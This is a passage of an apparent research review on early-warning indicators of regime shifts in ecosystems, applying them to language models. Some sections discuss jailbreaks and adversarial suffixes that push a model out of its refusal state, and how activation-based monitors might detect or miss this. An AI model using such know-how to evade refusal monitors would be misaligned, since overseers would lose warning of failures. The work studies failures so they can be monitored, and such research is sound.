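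In *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, Brock and Carpenter (2012) estimated the predictable part of a system's motion separately from its random part to distinguish growing noise from weakening stability. The estimates became much less certain close to the transition, when an observer would need them most.

Very strong noise can cause flickering, as it did in the noisy grazing simulation. *Flickering as an early warning signal* argues that flickering may begin long before a bifurcation, and that slowing down is then irrelevant. Flickering can serve as a warning only if the early jumps are tolerable, and in a language model each jump might already be a refusal failure.

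### Whether anyone can foresee a chance jump

Even a chance jump takes some time, and ecologists have disagreed about whether that time can be used for warning. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations under constant conditions and selected those that collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation often rose before these collapses. Boettiger and Hastings cautioned that researchers who study only historical data series that ended in collapse may find a warning signal that is not evidence of lost stability. Drake (2013) was later more hopeful, suggesting that the same pattern might be used to forecast chance collapses.

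Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied with a second simulation, in which the system had only one stable state and so could not collapse into another. From thousands of runs, they selected those that had moved unusually far from the stable state. Kendall's tau for both indicators again tended to be positive. The indicators therefore tended to rise during large excursions, whether or not these ended in a transition.

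They explain the pattern with a result from large deviation theory, which deals with rare random events. Large excursions are rare but quick, with the system moving outward about as fast as it would fall back from the same distance. Successive steps in the same direction raise the autocorrelation, and the unusual distance raises the variance.

The two-valley landscape shows how little warning this leaves. At $D = 0.05$, the ball takes about 3 time units to roll down from near the ridge ($x = 0.1$) to near the valley floor ($x = 0.9$). A successful climb takes about as long, after an average wait of 660 time units. If an observer raises the alarm when the ball is halfway to the ridge, at $x = 0.5$, the ball has only about a one in 40 chance of reaching the other valley floor before returning to its own. At $x = 0.2$ the chance is still only one in five, and most of the available time has passed.

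So Drake's proposal works only in a narrow sense. An excursion can signal an imminent jump, but the lead time is short and most alarms are false. Boettiger and Hastings add that a signal that is fast for the system may or may not be fast for the people managing it. Software can inspect a language model's activations at every token, so a lead of a few tokens might be enough to stop a reply, if false alarms did little harm.

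### Conditions that change too fast

A rate-induced transition needs neither noise nor a loss of stability. One of the examples that Ashwin and colleagues give is a fold equation whose stable state slides along at a steady speed $v$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x + \lambda)^2 - 1, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = v$$

If $\lambda$ stops at any value, the system has a stable state at $x = -\lambda - 1$ with a recovery rate of 2. An analyst who checked the stability of every fixed $\lambda$ would find nothing wrong. But consider the position relative to the moving landscape, $y = x + \lambda$. Its equation is

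$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y^2 - (1 - v)$$

For $v$ below 1, $y$ settles at $-\sqrt{1-v}$, so the system follows the moving state at a fixed distance, which is 0.5 when $v = 0.75$. For $v$ above 1, $y$ cannot settle at any value, and the system escapes even though a stable state exists at every moment.

In the moving frame this is an ordinary fold, with the speed as its control parameter. Ashwin and colleagues therefore expected the usual indicators to work for rate-induced transitions that, like this one, reduce to a local bifurcation. Here they can help only if the speed increases slowly. At a constant speed of 0.75, the variance is twice its value at rest but has no trend. At 1.1, the system never settles, so there is no baseline for comparison. For rate-induced transitions in general, Ashwin and colleagues saw no reason to assume that the indicators would give useful predictions.

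Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, tested this by adding noise to the same equation. They moved the stable state from one position to another, fastest in the middle, and kept the speed just below the critical level. Without noise the system always kept up, but with weak noise about 36 percent of the runs escaped. When the movement was fastest, the autocorrelation had only begun to rise, and the variance did not rise noticeably until later. The escapes were also delayed. They were most frequent about 1.5 time units after the fastest movement, and both indicators had risen by then.

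This would be hard to use in a practical monitor. Ritchie and Sieber calculated the indicators from the distribution of all possible runs at each instant, whereas someone watching a single run has to average over a window of time. Nearly all of the movement happened within about two time units, or four times the recovery time, so a window long enough for a decent estimate would cover most of the event.

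Later papers differ on how far the result extends. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) cites it as a counterexample to the view that rate-induced transitions come without indicators. *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) found that both indicators rose before a rate-induced collapse in a simple model of the Atlantic's large-scale circulation. That finding depends on dating the collapse to about step 450, and the date is partly a judgement when a system drifts away gradually. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) calls the indicators ineffective for both rate-induced and noise-induced transitions, while *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) says only that they may fail. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the indicators do rise in some rate-induced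 cases but no general theorem guarantees it.

Other signals may do better. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* trained neural networks on many simulated runs of the ocean circulation. The networks detected subtler features of the distribution than its variance, and could predict tipping in a single series even when all three mechanisms acted together. So a change can be predictable even when the standard indicators miss it. But this method needs training examples from a system close enough to the one being watched.

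A rate-induced change need not be permanent. In a peat soil model that Ritchie and Sieber describe, warming faster than a critical rate makes the soil release a sharp burst of carbon, known as the compost bomb. The soil has only one stable state at each fixed temperature, so it cannot become trapped in another. The burst would look like a collapse to someone who saw only its first half.

### Large shocks

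A single large disturbance can push a system across the boundary in one step. In the two-valley landscape, any push of more than 1 from the valley floor towards the ridge will do this. The variance and autocorrelation before the push contain no information about when it will come, because its cause lies outside the system. Boettiger and colleagues give the example of lakes that alternate between high and low cover of an invasive water plant because of regular floods. Weather data would be more useful for forecasting these shifts than measurements of the plants.

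The indicators can still help estimate how large a shock the system would survive. Suppose a constant force of 0.3 pushes the ball in the right-hand valley towards the ridge, so that $dx/dt = x - x^3 - 0.3$. The stable state moves to about 0.79 and the ridge to 0.34, so the distance between them shrinks from 1 to 0.45. The recovery rate drops from 2 to about 0.86. A push of 0.5 that was harmless before now causes a collapse, and the slower recovery would have shown that the system had become more fragile.

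*Phenotypic states become increasingly sensitive to perturbations near a bifurcation* describes this in living cells. The researchers used a synthetic gene circuit with two stable states, one of which makes cells glow strongly. They exposed the cells to eight kinds of stress, including heat, salt and alcohol, and measured what fraction switched state. A single boundary between the states accounted well for all eight results. Raising the concentration of a control chemical moved the boundary closer to the glowing state, but the average glow of the cells that had not switched stayed about the same. Tracking that average alone would therefore not have revealed that the glowing cells were becoming easier to switch.

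If an adversarial suffix acts as a shock of this kind, researchers could not use earlier refusals to predict when a user will send one, but they might be able to use them to estimate how strong a suffix the model can withstand.

### Systems that never sit still

Everything so far assumes that the system stays near a stable point between disturbances. Hastings and Wysham (2010), in *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning*, argue that many ecosystems do not behave like a ball in a smooth landscape, because environmental variation interacts with strongly nonlinear growth. The argument that variance and autocorrelation rise before an abrupt change does not apply without a smooth landscape.

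One of their models follows a species living in eight connected patches. Its population can switch between wild swings and regular cycles even when the conditions and the noise level stay the same. In their food chain model, the top predator vanished without any earlier change in variance. Before the extinction, the chain behaved chaotically, with numbers that stayed within limits but never repeated. A small increase in environmental randomness ended this pattern. Mathematicians call a sudden change in a chaotic pattern a crisis.

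The indicators can move in opposite directions before a crisis. Boettiger and colleagues reproduce a model by Schreiber (2003) in which predators hunt a fast-growing, chaotic prey population. As predation increases towards the level at which the prey dies out, the variance of the prey population falls while its autocorrelation rises. An alarm based on rising variance would therefore indicate falling risk as the prey approached extinction.

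Some apparent transitions require neither a change in conditions nor a random disturbance. In 1998, Hastings published a model of shore animals whose larvae drift along a coast. The simulated population takes thousands of years to reach its long-run behaviour, and on the way it can alternate between regular cycles and chaos, switching within a few years. Because the system is still settling, it has no earlier equilibrium whose stability an observer could measure.

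A collapse can also come without warning when it spreads from a neighbouring area. In some models of dryland vegetation, each patch of ground has its own fold, but neighbouring patches influence one another. A local collapse can then spread across the whole landscape while most patches are still far from their own folds. Measurements in those patches would show no slowing down before the collapse reached them.

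### Collapses visible in only one variable

The most awkward case is a true fold, approached slowly and with weak noise, that still gives no warning. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found one in a model of a predator that eats only the adults of its prey. With juveniles $J$, adults $A$, predators $P$ and a predator death rate $m$, their equations are

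$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = A - \frac{J}{1+J^2} - 0.05J$$

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{J}{1+J^2} - AP - 0.1A, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = AP - mP$$

Juveniles mature at the rate $J/(1+J^2)$, which falls when they become too crowded. The predator population is steady only when $A = m$, so in equilibrium the adults produce $m$ juveniles per time unit. The juvenile population is then steady only if its combined losses, $J/(1+J^2) + 0.05J$, also equal $m$. These losses have a local peak of about 0.553 near $J = 1.12$. If $m$ rises above that, juveniles accumulate, crowding slows their maturation, and the predators run out of adults to eat.

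Near the peak, a few extra juveniles barely change the losses, so a surplus of juveniles lasts a long time. A surplus of adults feeds the predators, which soon reduce it. The slowing down therefore occurs almost entirely in the juveniles, although the predators are the ones that collapse.

Boerlijst and colleagues raised the predator death rate in small steps towards the fold and computed their statistics over 50,000 time units at each step, so a shortage of data does not explain the missing warnings. The adults and predators showed no warning under any kind of noise. The juveniles showed one when noise affected the juvenile death rate, or when independent noise affected all three groups. When noise affected only adults, or affected all three groups identically, the juveniles showed no warning either, and autocorrelation fell in every group as the collapse approached.

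The result for identical noise follows from the equations. A bad spell kills juveniles, but it also kills predators, so more adults survive and reproduce. Near the fold, these two effects on the number of juveniles almost cancel. Environmental change often affects a whole community at once, so identical noise may be the more realistic case.

*Which System Variables Carry Robust Early Signs of Upcoming Phase Transition?* objects to the method behind this result and recommends a full analysis of the model's eigenvalues, which give its recovery rates in different directions. This is good advice for someone who has the equations. Boerlijst and colleagues already accept that slowing down occurs at every fold, but argue that it need not appear in the variables people measure. Without the equations, an observer may not know which variable to choose.

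For a language model, this creates a second difficulty besides choosing a projection. Even a projection that captures the weakening direction perfectly will give no warning if disturbances do not push the activations along that direction, and the randomness in token sampling may not do so. Steering partly solves this problem because researchers can choose the direction of the push and then measure the recovery.

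### Expected signatures

The table applies when the observer has removed any trend and, except where noted, the noise is constant. Flat indicators fit several rows, so identifying the mechanism also requires testing for hysteresis or measuring recovery.

| Kind of change | Variance beforehand | Autocorrelation beforehand | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow approach to a fold | Rises | Rises | Yes, if there is a second stable state |
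| Slow approach to a transcritical bifurcation | Usually rises | Rises | Usually none |
| Smooth change with a period of high sensitivity | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | None |
| Jump under constant noise | No trend, apart from a brief final excursion | No trend, apart from a brief final excursion | Two states coexist, but the system can jump back by chance |
| Jump under growing noise | Rises | Roughly constant | Two states coexist, but the system can jump back by chance |
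| Rate-induced transition | Flat, or rises late | Flat, or rises late | Only if there is a second stable state |
| Single large shock | Flat | Flat | Only if there is a second stable state |
| Crisis in a chaotic system | Can stay flat or fall | No general rule | Depends on the system |
| Fold, with the measurement or the noise in the wrong direction | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | Yes, if there is a second stable state |
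| Steady slide across a fixed threshold | Flat | Flat, but possibly high throughout | None |

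## How warning indicators have performed on real ecosystems

Ecologists watching a lake or a fish stock rarely know which kind of change is coming. They usually have one record, measured every few weeks or once a year, and no second copy of the ecosystem for comparison. Three large surveys have tested variance and autocorrelation on records like these, and the indicators did badly in all three.

### Three surveys of monitoring records

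In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) studied 126 records of 55 kinds of organism, from algae to seabirds, in British lakes and the North Sea. The records were 39 years long on average. The team looked for turning points, where a population's trend switched between rising, falling and level, and counted one as predicted if the indicator had changed significantly in the ten years before it.

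Variance gave a signal before 16 of 80 turning points (20 percent), and autocorrelation before 19 (24 percent). The paper's headline figures of 9 and 13 percent are lower because they divide the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Most signals were false alarms, since 90 of the 106 variance signals and 72 of the 91 autocorrelation signals were not followed by a turning point within ten years. Burthe and colleagues also tested whether signals and turning points were linked in time more consistently than chance would explain. Two of the 35 records with turning points showed such a link, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5 percent level.

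The survey defined turning points and signals loosely. A turning point could be as mild as a growing population levelling off, which need not involve any loss of stability, and a signal could be the moment an indicator started or stopped rising. The survey is therefore good evidence against using the indicators to predict change in general, but weaker evidence about whether they predict bifurcations.

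In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) chose cases that suited the theory better. They used five lakes with a known sudden shift and a known mechanism that could produce two stable states, such as competition between water plants and algae. The lakes provided 16 time series leading up to a shift, measured every two weeks or every month. The researchers calculated autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations.

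At least one of the four indicators moved in the expected direction in 14 of the 16 series, about what chance would produce. An indicator with no predictive value would move the right way about half the time, and there were in effect only three indicators, because autocorrelation and the slow-to-fast ratio agreed in every series. Three coin tosses per series would, on average, give at least one success in 14 of 16 series. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in only five series. Of the 64 trends, three were statistically significant for more than half of the window lengths the researchers tried. Seventeen trends were already present when the researchers cut the record back to three years, so they could not have indicated when the shift would come.

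Gsell and colleagues had no comparable lakes without a shift, so they could not measure how often the indicators raise false alarms. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) could measure this in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. They studied 18 communities, the plant plankton and the animal plankton in each of nine lakes around the world. They first identified the communities that had passed through something like a fold, requiring a sudden break over time, a matching break when they plotted plankton against temperature and nutrients, and two separate clusters of plankton density. Only four communities qualified, each in a different lake.

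That left 44 series from communities approaching such a transition and 242 others. For each method, the researchers removed trends and seasons in whichever way gave the most correct predictions in the lakes with transitions, so the results are close to a best case. The most accurate approach combined several kinds of plankton and added each new measurement to a growing record. It was right 59 percent of the time on monthly data and 71 percent on yearly data, but both uncertainty ranges included 50 percent.

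Some methods did well on only one part of the test. The table shows the best overall indicator, which finds the combination of plankton groups whose fluctuations persist longest, and EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated transitions.

| Method | Hits, monthly data | False alarms, monthly data | Hits, yearly data | False alarms, yearly data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most persistent combination | 62% | 51% | 70% | 48% |
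| EWSNet, original scale | 92% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, rescaled data | 12% | 23% | 8% | 3% |

On the original scale, EWSNet caught nearly every transition because it raised an alarm for nearly every series. On yearly data, it raised alarms slightly more often when no transition was coming than when one was. Some of the 242 comparison series were heading for a different kind of abrupt shift, so a few of the false alarms may have preceded a real change. The 44 transition series came from only four communities, so all of these percentages are uncertain.

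Results can vary as much within a single ecosystem. For a major shift in the central Baltic Sea, *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* found clear warnings with some methods and weak or no warnings with others. The paper recommends using several methods together, but an observer before the shift would not have known which to trust.

### Why alarms are false

Some false alarms come from genuine slowing down. In *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) used the grazing model described earlier, changing only the largest biomass the pasture can hold. When this maximum is 10, the biomass collapses at a fold. At 5.2 it falls steeply but without a jump, and at 2 it declines gently and reversibly. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the last.

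The equation shows why. With a maximum of 2 it becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right) - c\,\frac{x^2}{x^2+1}$$

Each grazing rate $c$ now has exactly one stable biomass above zero, and differentiating the right-hand side there gives the recovery rate

$$\lambda = x - 1 + \frac{2-x}{x^2+1}$$

Without grazing, the biomass is 2 and the recovery rate is 1. At $c = 1$ the biomass is 1 and the recovery rate has halved to 0.5, so the variance, $\sigma^2/2\lambda$, has doubled. At $c = 2$ the biomass is about 0.47 and the recovery rate is back up to 0.73. Someone with data only up to $c = 1$ would see both indicators rising, as they do before a fold, although this pasture has no fold.

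This is a false alarm if the indicators are meant to predict a bifurcation. As a warning that the system has become more sensitive, it is correct, because disturbances at $c = 1$ last twice as long. Kéfi and colleagues recommend using the indicators to detect such changes in sensitivity. They add that the indicators do not measure the distance to a transition, so a reading is meaningful only when compared with a baseline.

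Other false alarms come from changes in the disturbances. Stronger noise raises only the variance, and Ditlevsen and Johnsen's rule that both indicators must rise would screen it out. But real disturbances often have a memory, as when one dry month tends to follow another. Suppose that the noise in $x(t+1) = \varphi\,x(t) + \text{noise}$ has a lag-1 autocorrelation of its own, $\psi$. The lag-1 autocorrelation of $x$ is then

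$$\rho_1 = \frac{\varphi + \psi}{1 + \varphi\psi}$$

With $\varphi = 0.5$, an increase in $\psi$ from 0 to 0.5 raises $\rho_1$ from 0.5 to 0.8. It also raises the variance of $x$ by two thirds, even if the variance of the noise stays the same. Both indicators therefore rise while the recovery rate stays constant, and the strict rule fails. Something similar could happen in a conversation with a language model if the user's messages began to stay on one subject.

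### Why the indicators miss real transitions

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often an indicator misses a transition. They used three time series: a simulated population driven through a fold, a laboratory population of water fleas driven towards a crash, and part of an Antarctic ice-core record. They fitted two equations to each series, one with constant stability and one that drifts steadily towards a fold, and generated 500 artificial series from each equation. They then set the alarm so that 5 percent of the stable series triggered it, and counted how many of the drifting series also did.

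| Original series | Measurements | Caught by a rising trend in variance | Caught by comparing the fit of the two equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

An alarm that went off at random for 5 percent of all series would also catch 5 percent of the drifting ones. In two of the three cases, the trend in variance was therefore no more useful than a random alarm, even though every drifting series satisfied the theory's assumptions. Comparing the two equations worked much better, but the test favoured that method because the artificial series came from the same equations. A real ecosystem may follow neither. Still, the ice-core result shows that a series can contain enough information for a reliable alarm even when the trend in its variance is almost useless as a warning.

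Noise makes an approaching shift harder to detect. In simulations by Contamin and Ellison (2009), the power of every indicator fell rapidly as variability within and between years increased. Perretti and Munch (2012) found that the standard indicators perform poorly at noise levels common in real ecosystems. *Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise* (2022) cites that finding as a reason to estimate directly how strongly a system is pulled back towards its stable state.

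Infrequent sampling may explain some of the misses in the five lakes. Algae reproduce within days, so a monthly average covers several generations, and autocorrelation was low or negative in many of the series. Gsell and colleagues found no link between the sampling interval and the failures, but with 16 series they could have detected only a strong one. Choosing the right variable is also hard. The researchers used expert knowledge of each lake to choose theirs, and the indicators still contradicted one another.

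In some systems the indicators move the wrong way. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, describe work by Titus and Watson on "critical speeding up". If the system's state is pictured as a ball in a valley, the valley floor flattens as the system approaches a fold. If changing conditions instead squeeze the valley from the sides, the floor curves more sharply. The ball then returns to the bottom faster, so variance and autocorrelation fall, even though a smaller push can knock the ball out of the valley.

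### Records chosen because they ended in collapse

Many tests of the indicators use historical collapses, which creates a selection problem. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares it to a mistake in a California criminal trial. An expert witness calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched. The state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1968. In a city of millions, several people might match, so a person who matches may well be innocent, even though any one innocent person is very unlikely to match.

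For ecosystems, the innocent party corresponds to a system that collapsed by chance without losing stability. Such collapses may be rare among all ecosystems but still make up a large share of an archive that contains only collapses. The large, rapid swing before a chance collapse can also look like a warning.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated 266 populations that collapsed by chance, and cut each record just before the population fell below the density it needs to survive. Kendall's tau for variance and autocorrelation was still often well above its values in populations that followed the same rules and survived. Fitting an equation with a drifting parameter avoided false alarms here, since the estimated drift did not differ from zero in any of the 266, but Boettiger and Hastings warn that this method can produce them too.

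Cutting the series earlier would remove the final excursion, but an analyst would have to know where the stable state was, and that state moves as a real bifurcation approaches. An early cut would also discard the most visible part of a true warning. A comparison group is better protection. Carpenter and colleagues had an unmanipulated lake for comparison, and O'Brien and colleagues had a comparison group within their 242 series. Gsell and colleagues had none, because all 16 of their series ended in a shift.

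Researchers could easily make the same mistake with language models. They could collect transcripts that ended in a jailbreak, plot the activations backwards from the failure, and find rising variance in many of the transcripts. The analysis would be meaningful only if it also included similar conversations of the same length in which the model kept refusing. Such comparison cases are much easier to obtain for models than for lakes, because a researcher can run the same conversation hundreds of times.

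### More variables, or a direct measure of recovery

Marten Scheffer, a leading developer of the indicators, conceded part of the criticism in a 2017 interview with Resource, Wageningen University's magazine. He said that nobody can predict a shift because chance always plays a part, and that his group now prefers the term "indicators of resilience". That leaves only Veraart and colleagues' weaker claim that the indicators can show how fragile a system is. The surveys are evidence against that claim too, because an indicator that rises about as often in lakes without a transition as in lakes with one is a poor measure of fragility.

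Measuring several variables at once can help when the direction in which a system is losing stability is unknown. *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions* proposes using the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each variable fluctuates and how the variables fluctuate together. Its largest eigenvalue is the variance along the direction of greatest fluctuation.

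In the earlier example, component $u$ slows down and component $v$ does not. When a monitor recorded only $0.1u + v$, the variance of that measurement grew by 13 percent as $r$ fell from 1 to 0.01. If the monitor also records $u - 0.1v$, the largest eigenvalue of the two measurements' covariance matrix grows tenfold, as does the variance of $u$, and nobody has to know in advance which direction to watch. The method fails if the stable component is much noisier. If the noise in $v$ were ten times as strong, $v$ would have the larger variance throughout and the largest eigenvalue would stay constant.

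Methods that combine several variables have performed only slightly better in the field than single-variable indicators, as the lake survey shows. They would also be hard to apply to raw activations, because a covariance matrix is reliable only with many more observations than variables. A twenty-turn conversation gives twenty observations of several thousand variables, so the researcher would first have to reduce the variables to a few directions.

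Measuring recovery directly avoids much of this statistical difficulty. It worked for the cyanobacteria in the laboratory, but few lake managers can repeatedly disturb a whole lake to measure how fast it recovers. O'Brien and colleagues favour methods that estimate recovery from existing records by working out how a small change in each species' numbers affects all the others. They report that one such method, by Ushio and colleagues, accurately identified vulnerable periods in fish communities. These estimates could support a prediction even in a system without a bifurcation.

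### Classifiers trained on simulated collapses

A neural network might detect patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. Real collapses are too rare to provide enough training examples, so researchers train networks on simulated collapses and test them on real data, as Bury and colleagues did in 2021. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (Dylewsky, 2022) cites their work as evidence that networks trained on simple simulations can succeed on real climate records.

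Dylewsky trained networks only on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours. On new Ising runs, the network for abrupt transitions was right 96 percent of the time. The networks then faced a harder test on systems not used in training, scored by the chance that a network rates a run approaching a transition above one that is not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best scores were 0.94 on a simulation of dryland vegetation and 0.97 on one of brine moving through sea ice. On abrupt shifts in four large climate models, scores ranged from 0.90 to below 0.5. Dylewsky had selected these shifts for their abruptness without knowing their cause, so some may have had no detectable precursor.

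Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, tested transfer more systematically. They trained networks on one or more of three simulated systems, tested them on all three, and measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of transitions caught. The networks did well on the systems they were trained on, but their results on the others ranged from almost as good to no better than guessing.

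Transfer also depended on direction. A network trained on the vegetation model did well on a standard physics model of phase transitions, but the reverse worked much less well. Dylewsky and colleagues suggest that the warning patterns are stronger in the physics model. A network trained on weak patterns would then easily recognise strong ones, but not the other way round. With only three systems to compare, this explanation is a plausible guess.

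EWSNet's failure on lakes is consistent with this pattern, but O'Brien and colleagues used it without the further training its developers recommend, on data resembling the target system. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can simulate the target system well enough to produce such data might learn as much from the simulation itself.

That objection is weaker for language models. Researchers can produce thousands of real refusal failures, along with matched conversations in which the model kept refusing, so they do not need simulated collapses. But a classifier trained on one model and one family of jailbreaks may do no better than guessing on others.

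## What could count as stability in a language model

The theory needs five things, all easy to identify in the yeast experiment: a state (population density), a slow control parameter (dilution), a clock (days), noise (chance differences between cultures) and a restoring force (growth). They are not obvious in a language model, so researchers have to decide what to measure and what counts as the passage of time. A poor choice can make a warning signal meaningless.

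Researchers could plot a model's behaviour against at least six variables: the layers of one forward pass (a single run of the input through the network), the tokens it generates, the turns of a conversation, the number of examples in its prompt, the strength of steering, and the steps of fine-tuning. An experimenter sets the number of examples and the steering strength before a run, and nothing evolves from one setting to the next, so these two variables can't serve as measures of time. They could serve as control parameters, as the dilution factor did, but the experiment would still need a separate measure of time.

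| Plotted against | State | Slow control parameter | Noise | Restoring force | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Activation at one token position | None within a pass | None within a pass | Later layers undo some disturbances | Few steps, each with a different rule |
| Generated tokens | The text so far, summarised by a projection or score | Steering strength or pressure in the prompt | Random choice of tokens | Some evidence for staying on topic | The text never returns to an earlier state |
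| Conversation turns | The conversation so far, summarised in the same way | Pressure from the user, if it builds gradually | Random choice of tokens and the user's wording | Possible, but the evidence is weak | Few measurements, and the user changes course |
| Number of in-context examples | Needs a clock | The number itself | Choice of examples | Needs a clock | Neighbouring prompts share most of their text |
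| Steering strength | Needs a clock | The strength itself | Random choice of tokens | Needs a clock | Strong steering ruins the output |
| Fine-tuning steps | The model's weights | Mix of training data | Random choice of training examples | Towards whatever the new data rewards | The pull may not favour refusal |

In-context examples are sample questions and answers that a user places before the real request. Suppose a researcher adds compliant examples one at a time and plots the refusal projection. The prompt with 50 examples contains all the text of the prompt with 49, so neighbouring values will probably be similar. The lag-1 autocorrelation could therefore be high even though nothing is recovering from a disturbance.

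Fine-tuning does take place over time, in thousands of small steps with random variation between them. But each step changes the weights to fit the new training data. If those data contain no refusals, nothing pulls the model back towards refusing, and its old behaviour may last only until the updates happen to change it. Barez and colleagues discuss phase transitions and their internal precursors in this setting, as part of how models learn.

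A single hostile prompt, such as one with an adversarial suffix, fits none of the rows, because it is a shock and not a slow change in conditions.

### Layers as time

The formal case for treating layers as time is simple. In short form, the update that each layer makes is

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) notes that this is one step of Euler's method, which approximates the solution of a differential equation with a series of short, straight steps. The path also seems fairly smooth. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites findings that a linear map relates the activations of neighbouring layers almost perfectly, and that researchers can remove many layers with little loss.

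Stability is harder to define for a language model than for yeast, which grows by the same rule every day, because each layer has its own weights and so $f$ differs from layer to layer. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) cites work that located particular computations at particular depths. An activation that layer 10 would leave unchanged might therefore be changed by layer 11.

Activations do not seem to settle. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that the activations of ordinary text generally keep growing in length from layer to layer. A forward pass also has no noise, because the same input gives the same activations (apart from rounding), so any variance has to come from comparing different inputs.

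Language models also have few layers. In a system that ran forever, a deviation that shrank by 1 percent per step would die out, while one that grew by 1 percent per step would become enormous. After the 32 layers of OLMo-7B, the deviations would be at 72 and 137 percent of their original size, respectively. The bifurcation lies between these two cases, but crossing it would not suddenly change the output.

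Some disturbances shrink as they pass through a model's layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment that moved activations to new positions at various depths and followed them through the remaining layers. Activations moved in the middle layers tended to return towards their usual path. Those moved at the penultimate layer ended up far from it, but they had almost no layers left in which to return.

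Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a possible mechanism in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. To test whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one, they doubled the earlier layer's contribution, and the later layer opposed it more strongly. When they amplified the contribution beyond that, the correction began to weaken.

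They also calculated how a layer responds to a small disturbance in each direction. If the response is $\lambda$ times the disturbance, the layer multiplies the disturbance by $1 + \lambda$, which corresponds to $\varphi$ in the equation for critical slowing down. Where the correction was active, $\lambda$ clustered around two values in the directions the previous layer had written to most. Near $\lambda = -1$ the layer erased the disturbance, and near $\lambda = 0.5$ it enlarged it by half. So one layer can undo disturbances in some directions and amplify them in others. The correction also happens in undisturbed text, where it removes part of what the previous layer has just added, which differs from a pull towards a fixed state.

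### Stable regions of activation space

Researchers have also measured how far they can push an activation before the output changes. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts and recorded their last-token activations, $A$ and $B$, after the first layer. They replaced $A$ with the mixture $A + \alpha(B - A)$ for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, ran the rest of the model each time, and measured how far the final activation moved.

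When the prompts differed only in a last word with a similar meaning or role, the output changed at a steady rate. When the prompts had different likely continuations, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues called the areas with little change stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, while in untrained models the output changed at an almost steady rate. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Google's Gemma.

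*Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, traces the flat areas in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the flat areas, whereas holding the attention outputs constant changed little. The jump was sharper when more layers separated the disturbance from the measurement. This would happen if each layer shrank small deviations. If every layer kept 90 percent of a deviation, about 4 percent would remain after thirty layers.

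The direction of the push matters too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer and recorded the angle at which the output changed by more than a set amount. They did this for directions that represent concepts, such as gender or wealth, and for mixtures of two. Let $a$ and $b$ be the sizes of the push along two concept directions, and $a_0$ and $b_0$ the sizes that would be enough on their own. The boundary of the flat area roughly followed

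$$\left(\frac{a}{a_0}\right)^p + \left(\frac{b}{b_0}\right)^p = 1$$

A model that responded equally to the pure directions and their mixtures would give $p = 2$, and random directions gave about 2. Concept directions had a median of 2.3, so for two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be pushed about 5 percent further than either one alone to have the same effect. The difference is small, but it appeared in all six models tested, including one from the Gemma family.

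The models were also generally more sensitive to concept directions than to random ones. A researcher who tests a model's stability with random pushes might therefore overestimate how well it would withstand a push along the refusal direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the flat areas may reflect general robustness rather than error correction.

Finlayson and colleagues studied refusal by moving activations around a circle and measuring how much the next few layers spread neighbouring points apart. They call an area of low spreading a basin, because points in it end up closer together than points around it. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, many token positions had two basins along the refusal direction. One contained activations from the model's refusal to answer a question about poisoning someone, and the other contained activations from its answer about why the sky is blue.

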